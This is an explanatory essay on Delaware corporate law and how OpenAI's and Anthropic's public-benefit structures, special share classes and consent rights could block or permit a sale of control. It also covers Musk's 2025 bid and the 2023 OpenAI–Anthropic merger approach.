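# Could OpenAI or Anthropic be sold against its mission? Change-of-control safeguards at two public benefit corporations

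## What is a change of control, and does public benefit status prevent one?

OpenAI Group PBC is the American company that develops ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The business is now a for-profit corporation. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and appoints its directors through a special class of stock, Class N. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

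Anthropic PBC, a rival that seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, develops the Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, its stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's good over the long term. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors through its Class T stock. Anthropic filed publicly for a listing in October 2026, and press reports give 19 November as the date its shares will start trading on Nasdaq.

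Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under the law of Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate. A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or plan to be. Delaware's default rules allow a buyer to acquire a PBC and abandon its public benefit.

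### The routes to control

A change of control is any transaction or event that lets a different person or group choose the majority of a company's board or direct its business. It can happen in six main ways.

- In a merger, two corporations become one. The company that continues to exist is the surviving corporation, and its charter governs from then on. A buyer often forms a new subsidiary and merges it into the target, so that the target survives with the buyer as its only stockholder.
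- In a tender offer, the buyer offers to purchase shares directly from the stockholders, usually on condition that enough of them accept.
- In a sale of assets, the corporation keeps its stockholders but sells what it owns. For an AI company that would mean its models, code and contracts for computing power.
- In a proxy contest, an investor asks the other stockholders to vote for its candidates in place of the sitting directors. It does not have to buy a majority of the shares first.
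- A charter amendment can move control with no sale at all, by changing which shares elect directors or by cancelling the rights of a special class.
- A company goes private when a buyer acquires all of its publicly traded shares and ends the listing. The last step is normally a merger that pays off the holders who did not sell.

Takeovers often combine these methods. A hostile bidder may start with a tender offer, run a proxy contest to remove directors who resist it, and finish with a merger.

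### How Delaware decides a merger

Section 251 of the Delaware General Corporation Law sets out the default procedure for mergers. The board of each merging corporation must first adopt a resolution that approves a written merger agreement and declares it advisable, so stockholders cannot start a merger without the board. The agreement must state what stockholders will receive for their shares, which may be cash, shares in another company or other property. It must also state any changes to the surviving corporation's charter, which may be replaced entirely.

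The company then gives every stockholder, including holders of nonvoting shares, at least 20 days' notice of a meeting, with the agreement or a summary of it. By default, holders of nonvoting shares can't vote on the deal. A majority of all outstanding voting stock must vote in favour, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 80% of the voting shares attend, the deal needs more than 62.5% of the votes at the meeting.

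Once each side has adopted the agreement, the companies file it, or a short certificate in its place, with Delaware's Secretary of State. The surviving corporation's charter then changes automatically as the agreement provides. Stockholders do not vote separately on the new charter, because their vote on the agreement covers both the price and the charter. The agreement can also let the board cancel the deal after stockholders have approved it but before the filing takes effect.

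Listed companies, and companies with more than 2,000 stockholders of record, have a quicker path under section 251(h). The board signs a merger agreement, and the buyer makes a tender offer for all the voting stock. If the buyer ends up with the percentage that would have carried a vote, it can complete the merger without a meeting, and holders who did not sell receive the same price as those who did. If the law or the charter would have required a particular class of stock to approve the merger, the buyer must reach the threshold in that class too. A charter can block this path by expressly requiring a vote. Section 253 of the Delaware Code, *Merger of parent corporation and subsidiary corporation or corporations* (2022), provides another shortcut for the last stage of going private. A parent that already owns at least 90% of each voting class can absorb the subsidiary without a vote of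 the remaining holders.

A board could not remove a public benefit clause by putting a new holding company on top of the existing company. Section 251(g) allows that reorganisation without a stockholder vote, but it requires the holding company's charter to match the existing company's charter, apart from formalities such as the name.

### Asset sales and large stockholders

Sales of assets follow almost the same rule. Under section 271, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter, a corporation that sells all or substantially all of its assets needs approval from its board and from the holders of a majority of its outstanding voting stock, again on 20 days' notice. The assets of wholly owned subsidiaries count as the company's own, so a board cannot avoid the vote by moving the business into a subsidiary and having the subsidiary sell it.

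The statute does not define "substantially all". The leading case is *Gimbel v. Signal Companies*, in which Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, considered whether the assets were "quantitatively vital" to the corporation, and whether the sale was out of the ordinary and substantially affected the corporation's existence and purpose. Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide* describes a test that depends on the nature of the assets as well as their size. *Del. Chancery Addresses “Substantially All” Issue in Asset Deal Challenge* (2023), a post for deal lawyers, describes that standard as very flexible and its results as hard to predict. An AI laboratory would presumably need no vote to sell one minor product, but would presumably need one to sell its leading models and the means to run them. Many possible sales fall between those two cases.

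Section 203 deals with an investor that builds up a large stake without the board's agreement and then tries to force through a merger. The Delaware Code's *Business combinations with interested stockholders* (2022) bars a company from entering a "business combination", such as a merger, with an interested stockholder for three years after the investor became one. An interested stockholder is generally one with 15% or more of the voting power. The rule mainly protects listed companies. It does not apply if the board approved the merger or the share purchase beforehand, or if the purchase that made the investor an interested stockholder left it with at least 85% of the voting stock. The board and a supermajority of the other stockholders can also approve the merger later. Stockholders can take the company out of section 203 with a majority of the outstanding voting stock, under the text that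 the Delaware General Assembly's *SB69* amended in 2017.

This gives a reluctant board time and bargaining power. It does not stop a sale the board wants, because the board's prior approval removes the restriction. A patient bidder can also avoid the restriction by keeping its stake below 15% while it runs a proxy contest and wins a majority of the seats. The new directors can then approve its purchase before it buys the rest.

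### What the directors of a PBC must weigh

The rules described so far apply whether or not the target is a PBC, but the directors of a PBC, who make the first decision, have a different duty. Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires the board to manage the company "in a manner that balances" the three interests in section 362's definition of a PBC. The statute does not rank or weight them.

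When directors of an ordinary corporation sell control, the *Revlon* doctrine, named for a 1986 Delaware case, requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) describes this as a duty to focus singularly on the highest value. For thirteen years after Delaware created the PBC, no court decided whether the same duty binds a PBC board.

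The Court of Chancery answered this question on 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) recounts that MPower began trying to raise equity in late 2024 but failed. It then turned to two existing investors, one of which had two designees on the board, and the board set up an independent committee to negotiate with them. The investors received convertible debt that would raise their ownership from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85% on conversion, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). Other stockholders sued, alleging among other things that the committee had not properly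 tested the market for a better deal.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claims. He held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price when they sell control, because they must balance competing interests. He then applied the safe harbour in section 365(b), under which a director satisfies the duty to stockholders and the company if the balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The court read the last phrase as a bar on corporate waste, a very low standard. It left open whether judges should look harder at a PBC board's conduct in a sale of control. According to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, the court called such a test "PBC enhanced scrutiny" but never settled what it would involve.

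Directors also face little personal risk. Most charters free them from paying damages for breaches of duty, except for disloyalty, bad faith and a few other wrongs. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance does not fall within those exceptions unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning company stock does not by itself create a conflict over the balancing decision, so a director who would gain from a high price along with all the other stockholders can normally still vote on the sale.

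A PBC board can therefore turn down the highest bidder because it distrusts that bidder's plans, with much less fear of a lawsuit than an ordinary board would have after putting its company up for sale. This discretion protects the mission only if the directors want to use it that way, because it also covers a board that decides to sell. Its members can reason, perhaps correctly, that the company needs capital, that the buyer has plenty, and that the public gains more from a well-funded product than from one that is purer but failing.

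*Drakes Landing* is a single trial court decision, and the stockholders who sued wanted more money and did not challenge the committee's balancing as a whole. The ruling is therefore a weak guide to the opposite complaint, that directors accepted a good price but sacrificed the mission. People who care about the mission but own no stock cannot bring that complaint under the PBC statute, because under section 365(b) directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Stockholders must hold a minimum stake, set by section 367, to bring it.

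### The special vote that Delaware repealed

Section 363(c) of the PBC statute was once a direct obstacle to losing the benefit purpose. The Delaware General Assembly enacted it with the rest of the PBC law in *Senate Bill No. 47*, relaxed it two years later in *SB75*, and removed it in *House Bill No. 341* (2020).

| In force from | Approval needed to delete the benefit purpose, or to swap PBC shares for shares in an ordinary corporation | Shares that counted |
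| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 August 2013 | Two-thirds | Each class separately, voting or nonvoting |
| 1 August 2015 | Two-thirds | Outstanding voting stock |
| 16 July 2020 | A majority, under the general rules | Outstanding voting stock |

The 2013 version was the strong one. Because every class had to approve separately, the holders of just over a third of any class could block the change, even if the class was small and had no vote on anything else. The change of 2015, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Amendments to the DGCL* (2015) describes as a loosening of restrictions, took that power away from nonvoting stock. (Some accounts of the early law mention a 90% vote. That figure applied in the other direction, to an ordinary corporation that wanted to become a PBC. It fell to two-thirds in 2015 and to a majority in 2020.)

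Even before 2020, the merger rule's wording left out mergers in which stockholders received only cash. The last version, preserved in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), covered mergers that would turn the PBC's shares into shares or other equity interests in a company without the same benefit provisions. A separate provision required a two-thirds vote to delete the benefit purpose from the charter, but whether that covered a deletion made through the merger agreement itself is arguable. A cash buyer could avoid the question by leaving the charter unchanged at closing, becoming the only stockholder, and then approving the deletion with 100% of the votes. The repeal lowered the bar for deals paid in shares and for companies that wanted to drop the purpose on their own, but a buyer with enough cash could already get around the special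 vote.

The only sentence left in section 363 forbids a merger between a PBC and a nonprofit corporation that has no stock, so it does not apply to a commercial buyer.

### A sale of an ordinary PBC

A hypothetical PBC has seven directors and 100 million shares of a single class, each with one vote. Its charter names the safe development of AI as its public benefit. A large software company offers to buy the PBC for cash at a good premium and says openly that it plans to run the business purely for profit.

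The directors hire advisers, discuss the effect on the public benefit, and vote four to three to accept. None of the four has a conflict of interest. The merger agreement contains a new charter for the surviving corporation that omits the benefit purpose. The company sends notice of the stockholder meeting, where holders of 50,000,001 shares vote yes. After the filing, the company is an ordinary corporation with one stockholder, and its directors no longer have to balance a public benefit against that stockholder's profit.

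The three dissenting directors cannot veto the merger, and the holders of the other 49,999,999 shares cannot keep their stock. Under section 262, those who did not vote for the merger can ask the Court of Chancery to appraise their shares and award them fair value in cash. This may raise the price they get but does not undo the merger. A stockholder with a large enough holding might sue over the balancing duty, but the directors could invoke the safe harbour. If the company were already listed, the buyer could skip the meeting by buying the same 50,000,001 shares in a tender offer.

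Under the law in 2019, a buyer that paid in its own shares would have needed 66,666,667 votes, about 16.7 million more. The merger rule would have required no extra votes for the cash offer in this example.

If the board instead says no, the *Drakes Landing* reasoning gives the directors good legal cover for as long as they keep their seats. But in a company with one class of stock, the stockholders elect the board. If a majority of them want the premium, the bidder can nominate its own candidates and wait for the next election.

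So anything that stops such a sale has to come from outside the PBC statute, for example from the company's charter. Section 102(b)(4) of the General Corporation Law lets a charter require a larger vote than the default for any corporate action, or separate approval by a particular class of stock. A PBC's charter can restore the old two-thirds rule or give one holder of special stock a veto over mergers.

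The Delaware Supreme Court enforced such a clause in a dispute over Stream TV, a technology company. Stream's charter required a majority of its Class B stock to approve any disposal of substantially all its assets. The company had defaulted on its debts and agreed to hand its assets to secured creditors without that vote, but the court held that the vote was still required. Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law* summarises the wider point that section 271 has no unwritten exception for insolvent companies.

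The legislature later narrowed the result, and Section 272 now allows certain transfers of collateral to secured lenders without a stockholder vote. A charter clause that first took effect on or after 1 August 2023 blocks such a transfer only if the clause expressly covers it. A company that borrows heavily against its assets could therefore lose them to a lender even if its charter contains a veto that looks complete.

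Special stock can also determine who elects the directors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use it this way. If ordinary stockholders cannot replace the directors, the proxy contest in the example above would fail, and the merger would reach a vote only if the directors proposed it. Contracts are another possible barrier, since a company can promise an investor or a public authority that it will not sell without consent. The last possible barrier is a regulator with its own legal power over the deal, whatever the board and stockholders have agreed.

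## Has anyone tried to take over either company?

At least two approaches are on the public record. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, offered about $97.4 billion for everything OpenAI's nonprofit owned. In November 2023 OpenAI's own board reportedly proposed a merger to Anthropic. Both approaches came before OpenAI adopted its current share structure, and neither got far enough to test Anthropic's safeguards, so they are better evidence of how the people in charge behave than of how the current legal barriers work.

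### The offer for the nonprofit's assets

In early 2025, before OpenAI's business became a PBC, it was a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and any profit beyond that went to the nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shares for a bidder to buy. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* pointed out that Musk's group could instead offer to buy what the nonprofit owned, including governing control of the business and the right to profits above the caps.

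Musk's lawyer sent the board a letter of intent on 10 February 2025. In it, Toberoff (2025) proposed to acquire "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc. for $97.375 billion, which the buyers expected to pay entirely in cash. The letter named seven buyers and mentioned unnamed others:

- X.AI Corp. (xAI), Musk's AI company
- Baron Capital Group
- Valor Management
- Atreides Management
- Vy Fund III
- Emanuel Capital Management, the fund of the talent-agency executive Ari Emanuel
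- Eight Partners VC, the venture firm known as 8VC

The letter did not commit anyone to a sale. The two sides would first have had to negotiate a full agreement and obtain any necessary approvals. The buyers wanted a complete legal, financial and tax review of the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, including an audit and access to staff, and they alone would judge whether the results were satisfactory. They expected to close within 30 days of finishing that review. The proposal would lapse on 10 May 2025, or earlier if OpenAI declined in writing. The buyers based their price on the assumption that OpenAI's public statements about the nonprofit's ownership and "complete control" of the business were accurate.

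Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned the offer down on social media the same day, before the board had responded, as Fortune (2025) reported. He offered to buy Twitter, which Musk owned, for $9.74 billion. The board took four more days. According to counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against Musk that April, the directors commissioned legal and financial analyses, heard from senior employees, and rejected the offer unanimously on 14 February. (The filing gives the year as 2024, evidently a slip.)

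OpenAI gives its detailed case against the bid in the same filing. The filing is a pleading, written to make the offer look bad, so it is an imperfect guide to what the directors thought in February. OpenAI complains that the letter never acknowledged its mission, which is true of the letter's text. It argues that a takeover by Musk would endanger the mission, and cites a study in which xAI scored zero out of five for risk management. It also notes that Musk dismissed about 80% of Twitter's staff within six months of buying that company.

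Musk described his purpose in nearly opposite terms. SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as wanting OpenAI to return to being the "open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was". Both sides claimed to be defending the founding mission, so the mission statement alone could not have settled the dispute, and the nonprofit's directors made the decision.

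OpenAI's leaders had refused Musk before. According to OpenAI, he demanded majority ownership, control of the board and the job of chief executive when the founders discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017. He then twice proposed to absorb OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018 after the other founders declined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had written to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship".

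The 2025 refusal shows that a board without stockholders can dismiss a very large offer in days. The bidders could not buy shares through a tender offer or win a stockholder vote in a proxy contest. The directors also did not have to take the best price, as Fortune (2025) noted, because a nonprofit board's duty is to its charter. *Drakes Landing* later gave PBC directors a similar freedom.

The episode is weak evidence of the board's commitment to its mission, though, because directors who cared only about keeping their positions would also have rejected the bid. The bidder was a direct competitor who was suing OpenAI. Accepting would have ended the restructuring that the directors were considering, and Altman, who sat on the board, had already refused in public.

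### Why the bid mattered for price

In December 2024 OpenAI had announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC. Under that version, the business would gain more control over its own affairs, while the nonprofit would keep a stake and run charitable work in fields such as health care and education. As a charity, the nonprofit needed fair compensation for the control it would give up, but that control had no market price.

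On 7 January 2025, Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to open bidding for the nonprofit's assets, according to *Unsolicited offer complicates Sam Altman's plans to convert OpenAI*. The offer a month later put a public price on those assets. Fortune reported that it was much higher than what Altman was planning to pay, and that OpenAI would struggle to justify giving the nonprofit less.

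Suppose the directors had been ready to accept $50 billion in shares for the nonprofit's control and its claim on future profits. Before Musk's bid, they could have defended that figure with an independent valuation. Afterward, an attorney general could ask why a charity should take $50 billion from its own managers and investors when someone else had offered $97 billion in cash. The directors would have had to show that the offer was not genuine, explain why selling to Musk would harm the mission more than the extra $47 billion would help it, or ask for a larger stake.

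OpenAI objected to this effect in its counterclaims. It said that a restructuring might require a valuation of the nonprofit's interests, and that Musk had introduced a price from outside the process. It also quoted his counsel as saying that the group would match or exceed any higher bid, which threatened to raise the price floor further.

The $97.4 billion offer was still a poor measure of what control was worth, because it also covered the right to profits above the caps, and nobody can tell how much was for each. Musk's amended complaint of November 2024 had described all of OpenAI as a $157 billion business, so the offer for the nonprofit's part alone was about 62% of that figure. A competitor might also pay extra to remove a rival, and the bidders had not yet examined the accounts.

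Control is also hard to price at all. If the nonprofit exists to steer the development of powerful AI, no amount of cash obviously replaces its ability to do so. That is a good reason to refuse Musk's offer, but it also counts against OpenAI's December plan, under which the nonprofit would have exchanged control for a stake.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told California's Attorney General that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and consent rights over "any sale or other change-of-control transactions". The response attributes the decision to the board's deliberations, consultation with civic leaders, and discussions with the two attorneys general. Musk's bid may have contributed by making control more expensive to give up, but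 other groups were pressing the same point, and the timing alone doesn't show how much influence each had. The new plan removed most of the pricing problem because the nonprofit no longer had to be paid for surrendering control, though it still had to exchange its economic interest for shares of fair value.

### OpenAI's claim that the bid was a sham

In its counterclaims, OpenAI accused Musk and xAI of making an offer they never meant to complete, in order to disrupt its fundraising and restructuring. If that is right, the offer was not a takeover attempt in the ordinary sense. OpenAI brought two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. It asked for damages and an order against further interference.

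Some of the evidence OpenAI cited is awkward for the bidders. Musk's lawyer gave the letter to *The Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board. Ron Baron, whose firm was among the named buyers, told CNBC he had committed $5 million, or about 0.005% of the price. According to OpenAI, he also said the bid was pitched to him as a way to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at the company. OpenAI said in its filing that the $97.4 billion figure was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

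OpenAI's complaint that the group had done no due diligence is less convincing, because the group asked in its letter for permission to do it, which is normal at that stage. The complaint about money is stronger. The group promised that the purchase would not depend on outside debt, but its letter contained no evidence that the buyers had nearly $100 billion.

Musk's position in court also suggested that buying OpenAI was not his only goal. According to Kowatek's *Elon Musk's full offer letter to buy OpenAI reveals five key details*, OpenAI's lawyers argued two days after the bid that he could not try to buy the nonprofit's assets while suing to stop it from changing its status. His side replied that it would withdraw the offer if OpenAI abandoned the conversion. That reply is consistent with using the bid as leverage, but also with a real offer from someone who would have preferred that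 nobody got control of the assets.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI's counterclaims to proceed on 12 August 2025, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). Musk had invoked the litigation privilege, which protects statements people make as part of a lawsuit, but the judge considered his publicity for the bid too far removed from the courtroom to qualify (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so she did not decide whether the bid was a sham.

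The jury that sided with OpenAI in May 2026 did not settle the point either, because it found that Musk had brought his claims too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). A week later, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal.

### The merger proposal to Anthropic

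The earlier episode is in some ways more informative, because the proposal came from the body that controlled OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. That left four directors: Sutskever and the three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

Within days the board approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cites two people briefed on the matter, who said the board asked him about replacing Altman and potentially merging the companies. Amodei declined both. The news site The Information, which first reported the approach, said it was unclear whether the proposal led to "any serious discussion", as quoted in CoinDesk's *FTX-Backed Anthropic's CEO Declined OpenAI's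 Merger Offer* (2023).

Sutskever gave a fuller version under oath in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him for the lawsuit. He testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The Marketing AI Institute reports that he blamed "practical obstacles" for the collapse of the talks, named Toner as the director who suggested the merger, and described other directors as much more supportive than he was. Toner publicly disputed this. His testimony could be consistent with the first reports, since Anthropic could have been interested at first and still declined.

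Nobody has published proposed terms, and it is unclear which company would have survived. Delaware bars a PBC from merging with a nonprofit that has no stock, so Anthropic, which was a PBC, presumably could not have merged with the OpenAI nonprofit itself. The parties would have needed to use OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary or transfer assets. The Marketing AI Institute suggests that the obstacles involved both companies' agreements with investors, but that is a guess. The proposal ended before any investor or regulator had to decide whether to allow it.

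The episode does show that a board with a mission can want a merger. A right to block a sale protects a company against deals that the holder of that right opposes, but these directors were apparently willing to combine OpenAI with its closest rival over a weekend. They may have believed that this served the mission, since Anthropic also claimed to put safety first. Sutskever testified that the board "rushed" the process before Altman's removal because it was inexperienced, and the merger proposal in the days that followed may have been rushed too.

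A merger with a competitor can also involve conflicts of interest. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of that association. The lawyer also asked about an October 2023 article in which, as Sutskever remembered it, Toner had praised Anthropic. A lawyer's questions do not establish a conflict, but in a real sale a court or regulator would probably want to examine such links before trusting a board's claim to be acting for the mission.

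The directors lost power before they could try again. Later that week, after nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of them stepped down.

During the crisis, the executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but at the time his answer was "definitely" no. Two directors bound by the same mission disagreed about whether it required the company to survive, so it is hard to predict from the mission alone how a controlling board would vote on a sale.

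## Which sales can the OpenAI Foundation block?

The OpenAI Foundation can block a merger or a sale of major assets using rights in the PBC's charter, but those rights don't require it to. It has relied on them since the recapitalization of 28 October 2025, when the business became a PBC. In 2023 and early 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit board could pursue or refuse a deal on its own authority.

### Ownership and control

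The Foundation's financial stake is separate from its control. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stake at the recapitalization as 26%, worth about $130 billion. The percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the new investors own about 14% of the company. On that assumption, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who criticised the restructuring, estimates the Foundation's stake at 22.3%, or about $190 billion. *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports a lower figure from a tax filing, $167 billion for all the Foundation's assets including the stake. The difference may arise because tax filings value assets at a past date.

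The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares grows with the price above that threshold. The 2025 price implied a company worth about $500 billion, so the threshold is roughly $5 trillion before counting any new shares. The warrant gives the Foundation some reason to turn down an early sale, because a 2027 offer at double today's price would still be far below the threshold, and the Foundation might get nothing for the warrant unless its terms provide for a sale. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also warns that the warrant rewards speed where caution might serve the public better.

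The Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N stock. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, explain that under the charter the Foundation has a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one Class N share. It therefore fills every board seat. The charter authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, according to Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The single share above the round number is presumably Class N, so there may be only one.

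Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board. An investor could also buy every ordinary share on offer without being able to appoint a director.

### The six consent rights

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can take certain actions. Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI's nonprofit (the California agreement) lists six of these actions, partly in the charter's words. The Foundation keeps these approval rights as long as it holds Class N stock.

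| Subject | OpenAI Group needs approval to |
| --- | --- |
| Governance guidelines | Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines |
| Public benefit | Amend Article III of the charter, which contains the mission |
| Sales | Sign or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets |
| Class N stock | Issue any more of it |
| Voting stock | Issue or create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock |
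| Charter and bylaws | Change either, including by merger, in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects the Class N holder's rights |

Only the Foundation's right over sales covers a sale directly. Most of its other rights stop the company from getting around that right, for example by creating a new class of stock that could outvote the Foundation.

### What counts as a sale

"Deemed Liquidation Event" is a venture capital term for a sale that a company's charter treats as a liquidation. Startup investors often have a right to be paid before other stockholders if the company is wound up, and the term extends that right to certain sales. It usually covers a merger after which the company's old stockholders no longer hold a majority of the votes, and a sale or exclusive licence of substantially all its assets. The California agreement uses the term without defining it and leaves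 the details to "definitive documents", so OpenAI's definition could be wider or narrower.

If OpenAI follows the usual definition, a merger into a larger technology company would need the Foundation's approval, but one in which OpenAI absorbed a small company and its own stockholders kept 95% of the votes would not. A tender offer would normally fall outside the definition too, because the buyer deals with the stockholders, not the company. The Foundation's inability to block a tender offer matters less because the shares would not give the buyer control of the board.

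Many startup charters also let a specified portion of the preferred stockholders decide that a particular deal does not count as a Deemed Liquidation Event, which they use to waive their own payment rights. If OpenAI's charter has the same provision and attaches it to the definition itself, investors could perhaps use it to stop the Foundation from blocking a merger. A careful drafter would have prevented this, but it is one reason the exact definition matters.

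The second half of the right, over "any sale of material assets", probably covers more than the stockholder vote under section 271, because assets can be material without being "substantially all" of what a company owns. If OpenAI sold a product line that brought in a fifth of its revenue, stockholders would probably have no vote, but the Foundation could make a good case that its right applied. The test is whether the assets are material to OpenAI Group and its subsidiaries "taken as a whole", so OpenAI could not avoid the right by first moving the product line into a subsidiary.

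The word "sale" may not cover a lender seizing collateral after a default, because the lender has not obviously bought anything. OpenAI's charter is also recent enough that section 272's exception for secured lenders applies unless the charter expressly rules it out. The words in the California agreement do not mention lenders.

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval before it signs a definitive agreement, but its executives can negotiate and even sign a nonbinding letter of intent without that approval. Once the Foundation has approved the signing, it cannot veto the sale at closing. If the Foundation's board learned something alarming about the buyer between signing and closing, the board would have to rely on any right to withdraw that the merger agreement gave OpenAI Group.

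### Why the charter mentions mergers

The Foundation's right over charter and bylaw changes covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Delaware courts have decided cases on that wording.

A company can change its charter by amending it under section 242 or by replacing it through a merger agreement. Section 242 gives a class of stock its own vote if an amendment would harm that class's special rights. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), holders of Warner preferred stock claimed a separate vote on Warner's merger with Time because the stock's terms gave them a vote on harmful changes to their rights. The Court of Chancery held that they had no separate vote because the harm came from the merger, not from a charter amendment.

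*Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998) reached the opposite result because the stock's terms mentioned mergers. Avatex planned to merge into a shell company that it owned. Its preferred stockholders would receive common stock in the shell, and their special rights would disappear along with Avatex's charter. The terms of one series of preferred stock required a two-thirds vote of that series for any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that this series was entitled to vote on the merger, but that another series, whose terms did not mention mergers, was not entitled to a vote.

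Courts have applied the distinction to sophisticated investors too. In *Benchmark Capital v. Vague* (2002), a venture capital firm had negotiated protection against harmful changes to its preferred stock, but the terms did not mention mergers. The company then used a merger with its own subsidiary to place a new investor ahead of the firm, and the Court of Chancery refused to block the merger.

OpenAI's charter has the wording that worked in *Avatex*, so the Foundation could refuse a merger of OpenAI Group into a shell whose charter had no Class N stock. In *Avatex*, the protected series could vote on a "repeal", and the court reasoned that eliminating the old charter fitted at least one of the three verbs in that provision. OpenAI's list differs slightly: it covers "amend, supplement or otherwise modify" but not "repeal". A buyer's lawyer might argue that abolishing a charter does not modify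 it, but a court would probably reject that argument.

The Foundation's right to approve changes to the public benefit may have a more serious gap. As quoted in the California agreement, OpenAI Group needs approval to "amend any provision of Article III", but the quoted text doesn't mention mergers. Suppose OpenAI Group merged with its own subsidiary, and the only change was a new charter with a weaker mission, so every stockholder kept the same shares. This wouldn't be a Deemed Liquidation Event under the usual definition, because nobody would have sold anything. Under *Warner*, it may not be an amendment of Article III either.

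The Foundation would still have a good argument against a merger that bypassed its right to approve changes to Article III. That is one of its Class N rights, so bypassing it would harm the Foundation as the Class N holder. The charter may also cover mergers explicitly. Venture charters often begin their list of actions that need approval with language covering anything the company does "directly or indirectly", by merger or otherwise, but the California agreement does not reproduce the opening words of OpenAI's list. The Foundation also appoints the directors who would have to propose the merger.

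### Changes that affect everyone

To veto a charter or bylaw change, the Foundation must show that the change would affect it adversely and disproportionately as the holder of Class N stock, not counting any loss on its ordinary shares.

Cancelling the Foundation's power to appoint directors would clearly require the Foundation's approval, because it would hurt only the Foundation. The company could suspend dividends without that approval, since this would hurt all stockholders alike and would not affect the Class N rights.

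It is harder to tell whether the Foundation could block a rule that looks neutral. For example, OpenAI Group could give its directors staggered three-year terms and let stockholders remove them only for misconduct. The rule would apply to every stockholder, but the Foundation would lose the most because it can normally replace directors whenever it likes. The word "disproportionately" ought to cover that. The company would probably reply that identical treatment can't be disproportionate, and a judge would have to decide whether to assess the rule by its wording or its effects.

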